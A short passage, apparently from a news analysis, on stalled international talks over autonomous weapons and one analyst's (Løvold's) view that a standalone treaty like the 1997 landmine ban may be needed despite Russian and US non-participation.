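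The talks have made a little progress. The group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "elements of an instrument", while its new mandate is to formulate the instrument itself. Both mandates left the instrument's legal nature open, however, and any state can still block the result.

Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the current talks, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could have clearer limits on targets, area and time because Russia and the United States could not veto them. But it would bind only the states that joined, and neither country has joined the mine ban.
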